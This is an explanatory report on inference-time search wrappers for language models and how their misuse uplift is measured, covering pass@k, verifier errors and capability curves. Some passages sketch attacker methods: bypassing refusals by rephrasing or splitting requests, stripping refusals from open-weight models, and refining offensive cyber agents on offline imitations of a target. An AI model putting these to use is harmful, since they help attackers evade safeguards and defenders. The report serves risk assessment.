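# Inference-time search for language models: does it raise misuse risk, and how is the uplift assessed?

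## What a search wrapper is and what the misuse question asks

A search wrapper is software that has a language model attempt the same task many times, scores the attempts, and keeps or extends the best ones, all without changing the model. Wrappers do well on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code or proving a theorem. Some harmful tasks also have checkable results, so the misuse question is whether a wrapper can turn a model that poses little danger by itself into a system that helps someone do harm, and how to measure that effect.

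A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of examples, that takes in text and produces text, including computer code. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. This is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is running the finished model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. Developers often count it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

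Using more compute at inference can improve a model's answers. A "reasoning" model uses it within a single attempt, by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, while a search wrapper uses it across multiple attempts. Someone with no means of training a model can still write a wrapper.

### A program rewritten until its tests pass

Suppose someone needs a small program that converts dates from one format to another, and has twenty tests for it, each pairing an input with the correct output. If they ask a language model once, its program might pass fourteen of the tests.

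To get further, the model needs a scaffold, meaning any software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. With a tool for running code, the model becomes an agent: it can act, see what happened and act again. The simplest scaffold is a plain loop, in which the model runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the program and runs the tests again. There is only ever one program, so a model that began with a bad idea may go on patching it for a long time. A search wrapper might instead start ten separate programs, run the tests on each, throw away the worst seven, have the model revise the other three in several different ways, and continue until one version passes everything. (The next section deals with the algorithms for doing this.)

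The tests here are the verifier, which is whatever the system uses to check whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier can also be another model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a wrapper that samples five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among them. Accuracy reached 71.2% under one scaffold and 79.4% under another, better than single attempts in both cases. Both model judges and tests can be wrong. A program that passes all twenty tests may still fail on a date they don't cover, and the wrapper can't detect this because it relies only on the verifier's score.

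Developers can also use a verifier during training, but that is not a search wrapper. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses software that checks mathematical proofs in both ways. One part of the work uses the checker's feedback to train the model, and the other uses it to steer a search at inference time.

The terminology is not settled. Some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the layer that operates during it. However, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that running systems keep rebuilding the scaffold, so the two words are best read as synonyms. Both are very broad. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) count any algorithm that can call a fixed model as a scaffold, including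 choosing among complete solutions and backtracking from partial ones, but also teams of agents and plain tool use. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) has a narrower category, search-based planning, for methods that explore, evaluate and select among several candidate solutions, and this is close to what "search wrapper" means. A result about scaffolds may therefore involve no search, which matters when reading the evidence.

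### Capability uplift, human uplift and marginal risk

"Uplift" is an even looser term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define it in contradictory ways. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) associates uplift studies with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it to mean the change in performance from one model version to the next.

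It helps to distinguish three quantities when assessing search wrappers. Capability uplift is the gain in a system's performance, without a human user, from adding search to the same model. Human uplift is the gain in what a person achieves with an AI system compared with what the same person achieves without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with available tools. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, describes it as the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Because risk combines the probability of a harm with its size, marginal risk is not a test score.

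Capability uplift and human uplift can differ widely, as the date converter shows. In this example, which uses invented figures, the model produces a fully correct program in 20% of single attempts. If a wrapper runs five independent attempts and the tests pick out any correct one, the success rate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, a capability uplift of 47 percentage points. If an experienced programmer who would get the converter right 98% of the time on her own uses the wrapped system, her human uplift is at most 2 percentage points, plus any time she saves.

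If a stronger model is right 97% of the time on the first attempt, search can add at most 3 points. But with this model, a person who cannot program goes from near zero to near certainty, so the human uplift is enormous, and almost all of it comes from the model rather than the wrapper. If a free website already converts dates, even that gain changes little, because anyone could have used the website. By the same reasoning, the marginal risk is near zero for a harmful task that people could already get done as easily. Conversely, a few points of capability uplift on a task that almost nobody could do before may matter more than forty points on a task that thousands of people can already do.

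The uplift a study measures depends heavily on its baseline. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", which despite its name is a form of human uplift. They define it as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the free website would count as part of the baseline. Their design compares people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The main measure is the ratio U = HAI/H, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. When H is zero the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the system has made something newly possible for that user. None of the three conditions isolates the effect of inference-time search. That would take two groups of people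 using the same model, one with the wrapper and one without. Vaccaro and colleagues do list scaffolding and inference compute among the factors that a study should fix in advance and, where possible, vary, but adding this comparison to a trial with human participants is expensive.

Human uplift also depends on which stage of a task is measured. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial in which 153 participants did actual laboratory work, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the multistage task.

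Published work does conflate capability uplift with marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a set of its results as capturing "uplift in offensive cyber capabilities: the marginal risk from advanced AI". These results are ratios of estimated total risk with and without AI, so they measure risk, and only the label is wrong. But a reader who trusts the label could easily compare the ratios with benchmark gains as if they measured the same thing.

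### Four links between search and harm

For a search wrapper to make misuse worse, four things have to be true:

1. Search raises the model's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check.
2. Some harmful tasks are checkable in this way and allow repeated attempts.
3. The wrapped system gives an attacker something that was not already available.
4. Safeguards on the underlying model do not prevent the use.

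These claims must be true of the same task and the same attacker. This is hard to show because the evidence for each claim tends to come from different experiments on different tasks.

The claim about performance has good support on harmless problems. Gai and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, in a tree of 85 calls, some proposing solutions and others combining them, and it solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. They then trained a copy of the model on transcripts of those runs and had it answer in one pass. Its score levelled off near 36%, so the wrapper added something that a model of that size could not learn just from the transcripts. But extra checking does not always help much. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding verification to coding agents and found that instructions at the start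 and reminders along the way brought only modest average gains, which varied from model to model. Independent review of the finished work looked more promising.

Some harmful tasks fit the pattern better than others. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) claims that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers", which is fair for hacking exercises where finding a hidden string proves success. The same paper allows only one attempt when the environment keeps the effects of earlier actions. A company's live network does this, because a failed intrusion can lock an account or alert someone, and the attacker cannot reset the network. Some kinds of search also require copying the environment's state partway through an attempt. The agent's software cannot do this in Terminal-Bench, where each command alters a container (an isolated software environment).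 *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore rules out methods that branch from the middle of an attempt, although starting again from the beginning still works. Outside computing, the check for success may be slow, expensive or unavailable.

Misuse risk also depends on what the attacker already has. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with, and that bad actors may have existing tools that serve them better. CSIS considers a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded. The assessor specifies the threat, establishes a baseline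 of the risk and defences that exist without the model, gives evidence of what the model adds, asks how hard that addition is to defend against, and states the assumptions. When they applied the procedure to past research, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

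A serious objection to marginal risk as a standard is that the baseline moves. If each release is compared only with the models already available, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increments can add up. The same objection applies to wrappers, since people can publish improved ones much more often than anyone trains a new model.

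How much safeguards can do depends heavily on who runs the model. A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests and can monitor how customers use it. Users can sometimes get round refusals by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, but a wrapper that makes thousands of attempts through a hosted service leaves a long record with the provider. With an open-weight model, the attacker can remove the refusals, and nobody else sees the attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might estimate the risk added by deploying an AI assistant. The developer estimates the risk with the assistant deployed, lowered according to how much time an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, and subtracts the risk that exists without the assistant.

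### Where opinions divide

One view is that wrappers add real risk because they are cheap and need no training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, an early survey of such techniques by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for under 1% of the training cost. A few, however, made the model up to about 100 times more expensive to run. Far more people can afford these techniques than can afford to train a leading model. Epoch AI concluded that safety policies need to restrict models before they reach a dangerous level, to leave room for improvements that others will add later.

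Others hold that the model matters far more than the software around it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success, the choice of scaffold 0.3%, and the task itself 32%. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), replacing an older Claude model with a newer one in the same scaffold raised a coding score from 49.0% to 73.2%, and stronger models' scores varied less between scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds for the same model, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.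 These are mostly comparisons of ordinary scaffolds, so applying them to search wrappers requires further argument.

Another position is that search helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Software maintainers can run a wrapper against a private copy of their code as often as they like and fix the flaws it finds. CSIS points to the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software but produced 11 patches. Attackers can still exploit flaws that haven't been patched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance.

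## How search turns many attempts into a better result

Search methods differ mainly in what a new attempt can use from earlier ones. In repeated sampling, every attempt starts from scratch. In serial revision, the model reworks its previous attempt. In tree search, it can return to an intermediate point in an earlier attempt and continue differently. In evolutionary search, it edits the best finished programs so far. All four methods depend on a verifier.

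### Repeated sampling with selection

The wrapper sends the model the same task description repeatedly. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A verifier scores the finished answers, and the wrapper either stops at the first one it accepts or spends a fixed budget and returns the best. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that, in simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping early matched the success rate of a fixed budget and cost 5 to 25% less.

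*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this already familiar method could go by giving models up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. It separated coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from precision, the ability to identify the correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open-weight DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The 56% includes every issue for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's grading tests, which someone fixing a new issue would not have.

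Without an automatic check, precision is harder to achieve than coverage. On a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the best method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting stalls because it selects the answer the model gives most often. When that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more certain to select it.

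### Serial revision with feedback

In the simplest form of serial revision, the plain loop, the model repeatedly revises one attempt using the verifier's feedback. The system usually keeps only the current version and a record of what went wrong, and it stops when a version passes or the budget runs out. The loop is a search wrapper in the strict sense only if the software also keeps earlier versions and returns the best version.

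This works very well when the feedback is precise. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave models 423 program specifications and asked for code with a proof of correctness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them in a plain loop with up to 50 model calls.

An agent can also get stuck in its loop, as in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, which describes agents that keep issuing the same command. Extra rounds do little to fix this. The paper therefore treats running more rounds within an attempt (the inner loop) and starting new attempts with the memory wiped (the outer loop) as separate ways to use compute.

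### Tree search over partial solutions

A tree search keeps several unfinished lines of work and decides which to continue. A recent example is the framework that Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues (2026), in *HyperMCTS*, built for planning tasks such as shopping within a budget. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an older method that estimates how good a decision is by playing out what might follow. It takes a request, an unmodified model, a verifier that scores complete plans between 0 and 1, a budget of B rounds and a limit on branching. Each round has five steps:

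1. Selection: starting from the request, the wrapper follows the most promising branch until it reaches a point it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several different next decisions.
3. Simulation: the wrapper takes one of them, and the model carries on to a complete plan.
4. Evaluation: the verifier scores that plan.
5. Update: the wrapper adds the score to the running average of every branch along the path.

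After B rounds the wrapper returns the complete plan with the highest score. "Most promising" has an exact meaning in the selection step. The wrapper takes the branch with the largest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n) + λH

Here Q is the average score of plans that went through the branch, n is how often the search has taken it, and N is how often the search has reached the branching point. The constants c and λ weight the second and third terms. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. In an invented example where c = 0.5 and the third term is ignored, a branch averaging 0.6 over eight visits gets 0.87, and one averaging 0.5 over two visits gets 1.04, so the search tries the second branch next although its average is lower. H, the framework's own addition, carries over results from other parts of the tree where the same decisions occurred together, for example the same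 flight and hotel chosen in the opposite order.

With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, a plain loop got 28.6% of plans entirely right, a serial revision method called Reflexion got 36.7%, and HyperMCTS got 47.3%. HyperMCTS's lead over the best alternative varied by model. It was 7.3 percentage points with Qwen3.6-27B, but only 2.7 and 2.3 points with the two other models that Xiao and colleagues tested.

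Other tree searches score unfinished work directly, which is riskier. In mathematics, a process reward model can score each partial answer, but the scores are noisy. Many methods keep only the newest partial answers, so one mistakenly low score can permanently eliminate a correct line of reasoning. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) lets the search return to older partial answers and reports higher accuracy for the same number of tokens.

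Search can also work without numerical scores for partial work. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model reads short summaries of all saved states and chooses which one to resume. The search ends when the model approves a proposed solution or reaches a turn limit. TreeFlex solved 54.9% of a set of software issues, compared with 43.3% for a rival framework with the same 9-billion-parameter starting model. However, both systems had extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

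A good plain loop sometimes beats a tree. In Yao's experiments, one tree design solved a wider range of medium-difficulty problems with fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest problems, where uninterrupted work mattered most.

### Evolutionary search over programs

Evolutionary search starts from a complete program and an evaluator that gives any program a score. The model writes changes to the program. *EvoMaestro* (2026) traces the approach from FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, through AlphaEvolve, which applied it on a larger scale, to later systems such as ShinkaEvolve, which searches more efficiently. The approach applies only where a solution can be written as an executable program and a computer can score it reliably.

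*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system resembling AlphaEvolve, to improve the rules by which a language model discards parts of its working memory. In each iteration, OpenEvolve draws a parent program from an archive, favouring recent programs with high scores. It shows the model the parent and a few similar programs, and the model writes an edit. The evaluator then tests the edited program in stages. The archive has separate cells for different kinds of program, and a new program is added only if it beats the program already in its cell. A mediocre program can therefore survive if it is the best of its kind, which keeps some variety for later edits to build on. The search stops after a set number of iterations.

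Most edits do not improve the score. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) found three programs that did in a trial run of 100 iterations on software for quantum computers, and the best of them cut running time by 19.9%. Scoring can also take a lot of computation because, as *GAE* (2026) points out, the evaluator has to run the whole program. When progress stalls, the system in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) makes a separate call to the model for new directions. The model itself may be part of the reason progress stalls. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that repeated edits pull programs towards forms that were common in the training data.

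The evaluator also needs protection from the edits. In the working-memory project, some edits altered code around the part of the program that the model was supposed to change.

### What k attempts are worth

The 67% for five attempts at the date converter came from a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

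pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% with 10 attempts, 92% with 50 and 99.4% with 100. The first 10 attempts add 40 percentage points, while the last 50 add about 7.

The value of p varies across a benchmark's tasks. If p is 0.05 for 40 of 100 tasks and 0 for the other 60, which the model never solves, one attempt per task gives an expected score of 2%. Fifty attempts per task raise it to 0.4 × 92%, or about 37%. The score can never pass 40%, however many attempts the model makes. Bay and Yearick prove that, in general, coverage approaches 1 minus the share of tasks that the model never solves as attempts increase.

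Putting the average p into the formula is a mistake. The average here is 0.02, which would predict 64% after 50 attempts instead of 37%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that this shortcut overestimates pass@k whenever difficulty varies, and that the correct method is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average. In Iyengar's data, a Llama model had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on mathematics problems, which would mean 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

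No experiment can show that p is exactly zero. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the older Pythia models solved none of a set of programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. That result is compatible with p = 0, but also with a success rate too small to show up in that many attempts.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, the standard estimate for one task is 1 minus the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. With one success in 20 attempts, a random ten include it half the time, so the estimated pass@10 is 50%.

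For whole benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are both negative. (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* prints the exponent as −b while also taking b to be negative. This is a sign slip, since coverage would then fall as attempts increase.) If b is −0.3, each halving of the remaining shortfall takes about ten times as many attempts once coverage is high. For a single task with p = 0.05, by contrast, the chance of failure halves every 13 or 14 attempts.

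Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference. On each mathematics problem they examined, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the simple formula predicts. But the easier problems are soon solved, so the average failure rate comes to depend mostly on very hard problems with tiny values of p, and it falls slowly. The fitted curve always approaches 100% success, so it cannot describe a benchmark like the one above, where 60 tasks are out of reach. Extending it far beyond the measured number of attempts can be badly misleading.

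### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

All these figures assume that the verifier recognises a correct answer and nothing else. Take the task with p = 0.05 again, with a verifier that accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In each attempt there is a 5% chance of an accepted right answer and a 0.95 × 5% = 4.75% chance of an accepted wrong one. Only 5 / 9.75, or about 51%, of accepted answers are right, and this share doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Iyengar gives the exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer:

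success = (r/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

where r is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. In the example, success is 33% after ten attempts, then levels off at 51%. A perfect verifier would have given 40% after ten and 92% after fifty.

The unsolvable tasks make this worse, because any answer the verifier accepts for them is wrong. With 50 attempts at each of the 100 tasks, the wrapper would return answers to about 95 tasks, and only about 20 of those answers would be right. More attempts also lower the share of accepted answers that are right, from 29% after one attempt per task to 21% after 50, because the later acceptances come mostly from tasks the model cannot do. In bug finding, the accepted wrong answers are false alarms.

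Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against much more thorough tests. Some wrong programs passed the ordinary tests, which limited accuracy however many attempts were made. When the researchers also penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free compute. With a penalty four times the reward for a right program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis.

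Later work supports the cap. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, for a given rate of false acceptance, the more attempts a task needed, the more likely its accepted answer is to be wrong. Human experts found the same pattern when they checked answers. Iyengar confirmed that wrong programs pass the ordinary tests more often when they come from stronger models. On one benchmark, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

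This is consistent with another of Stroebl and colleagues' findings, that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With those acceptance rates, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs in the first place.

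Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In data Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on these problems. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote raised success by 4.8 percentage points at 64 attempts.

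A verifier that rejects right answers does less damage than one that accepts wrong answers, because another right attempt may get through. With only one attempt, though, it can do more harm than good. When a model judge filtered single attempts at software issues, the share solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The cap does not apply to proof checkers or well-hidden strings, where false acceptance is practically impossible.

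### Tasks that remember failures

The formula for pass@k also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the task as it was. This holds for resettable tasks, which *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* calls "non-stateful". For example, a program file being analysed on one's own computer is the same after a thousand failures. Using many identical copies of the task works just as well as resetting it.

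Other targets track failed attempts and may lock an account or block the address a suspicious request came from. If the target shuts the attacker out after three failures, the 92% chance of success in the earlier example falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and extra compute doesn't change that. Even 14% may be too high, because a defender alerted by the first failure can make the second attempt less likely to succeed.

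Of the four families, tree search has the most demanding reset requirements because it returns to points partway through an attempt. HyperMCTS therefore requires histories that the software can replay or simulate, and TreeFlex saves a snapshot of the code at each point it might return to. Evolutionary search runs every new program from scratch. Serial revision can continue without any reset, but it cannot undo a harmful step.

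If a target keeps a record of earlier attempts, an attacker can still search on an imitation of it first. The same paper describes adversaries who gather information about a system, imitate its behaviour offline and improve their agent on the imitation before making one real attempt. Search then raises the chance of success only to the extent that the imitation resembles the target.

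## How the uplift from search is measured

The simplest measure of uplift is a model's score with search minus its score without it. But a ten-point gain on school mathematics is a very different achievement from the same gain on research mathematics, and either might come from extra spending rather than from the search method. Researchers have tried converting gains into training compute, plotting success against spending, and calculating the cost per success. To isolate the search method's effect, they also need to compare results at equal spending.

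### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Epoch AI set out the calculation in its December 2023 survey:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure it again with the technique added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well.
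4. Divide C′ by C.

Epoch AI searched published results for cases where a technique let a smaller model beat a larger one, rather than running its own experiments. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the technique's gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a trained verifier picked one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times more compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times more compute to produce.

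The survey also covers LATS, a tree search that raised GPT-3.5's score above GPT-4's on a set of programming problems. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 was trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS tried five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice per candidate, so it used about 80 times the inference compute of a single answer.

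Overall, the survey found that such techniques often improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would. This finding is now mainly of historical interest, since the estimates come from models several generations old. They also cover prompting, tool use and extra training, not only search.

Epoch AI had little confidence in its individual estimates, for good reasons. It generally kept the highest gain it found on each benchmark, and the original researchers may have picked benchmarks that flattered their techniques. Some of the larger models had also had too little training for their size, which made them easier to beat. For chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning, the first estimate was about 9 on several benchmarks. A second estimate, from models that were probably better trained and on mostly less mathematical tasks, gave between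 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. (The eighth result was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.)

The ratio can also become absurdly large when more training barely improves the score. For one combination of extra training and majority voting, a fitted trend gave a gain of 1.2 million. If no bare model can do a task, as with many tasks that require running code, C′ does not exist.

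The compute-equivalent gain also doesn't measure how much of LATS's improvement GPT-3.5 would have achieved by spending the same inference compute on ordinary repeated attempts.

### Capability curves

A capability curve plots a model's success rate against inference compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the recent work on these curves. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues for reporting curves instead of single scores, because a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

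McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, built such curves for six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many disciplines
- Terminal-Bench, the command-line tasks mentioned earlier
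- SWE-Bench Pro, real software engineering problems
- HealthBench, medical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians

Every model ran in the same simple loop, five times per task in each of two conditions. The model received oracle feedback after each submission in one condition, and only a confirmation that its answer had been saved in the other.

The runs were much longer than usual, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. So that runs could continue past the amount of text a model can read at once, the software used context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with the model's own summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent.

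To draw the curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. In symbols, the height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ·1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the best score in run i, and κᵢ is the token count at which the run first reached it. The last factor is 1 once the run has used that many tokens and 0 before. Suppose, for example, that three of five runs solve a task, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the other two never do. The curve stands at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget.

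That estimate assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, but a model told about the limit might work differently. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) therefore uses separate experimental treatments for imposing a cap and telling the agent about it.

A run also gets credit on the curve if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. In the previous section's terms, the curve measures coverage rather than precision. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

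### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at each benchmark's typical published budget with success at the largest budget they tested. When published budgets varied, they used the top of the range as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
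| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

These gains are not directly comparable, because the budgets grew by very different factors. HealthBench scores barely rose when the budget grew 625-fold, so that curve is flat. Terminal-Bench's budget grew by only 37%. If its curve kept the same slope on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below the 11.7 on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when the budget ran out. AISI also reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows small gains on these benchmarks mainly because its comparison starts from a budget that is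 already large.

McFadyen and colleagues do not define the ± sign in their error ranges. They report a FrontierMath gain without feedback of 11.4 ± 12.8, and the 12.8 can't be a standard error. Their curves never fall, so no model's gain can be negative, and the standard error of non-negative numbers cannot exceed their average. The ± is more likely to be the standard deviation across the six models or a 95% margin around their average, which are almost the same size for a sample of six.

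On either reading, the average gain on FrontierMath could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points. This result is especially uncertain because the test used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so 11.7 points equals about one and a half problems. It is reasonable to conclude that larger budgets helped on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but the data don't show on which benchmark they helped more or how much another model would gain.

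Newer models usually did better at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Comparing two generations at a small budget can therefore understate progress. AISI also found that on software and cybersecurity tasks, agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for higher spending. Models may be taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. If a performance curve rises because longer tasks now fit within the budget, the gain may not come from search at all.

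Published scores often omit the token limit, which is needed to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks and AISI's cybersecurity tests, and 42 gave no limit.

### The effect of oracle feedback

Allowing repeated submissions raised success on all five benchmarks. The gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where it also depended most on feedback. Models got about 24% of the questions right on the first submission in both the oracle-feedback and no-feedback conditions. Further submissions raised this to about 50% with feedback, a gain of 25.2 points, and to about 33% without it, a gain of 9.3 points.

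Lenient grading does not explain the difference. A language model graded the answers, and when McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample against two stronger models, they found that the grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. But oracle feedback helps the model by telling it whether its answer is right, so it can rule out a wrong answer and keep looking, or stop at a right one. Someone asking a question whose answer nobody knows can't provide this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues had already removed the multiple-choice questions, since a model with oracle feedback could have tried each option in turn.

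Oracle feedback also produced a statistically significant improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, where repeated submission raised the success rate by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it. The effect of feedback was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks.

Oracle feedback is a fair test condition if the real user would have an equally good check, such as a proof checker. For a harmful task, the result applies to real misuse only if the attacker has such a check. The comparison is also unfair if the search wrapper gets feedback and the plain loop does not, because the measured uplift then includes the benefit of the feedback.

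### Cost per success

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem as

v = C/R

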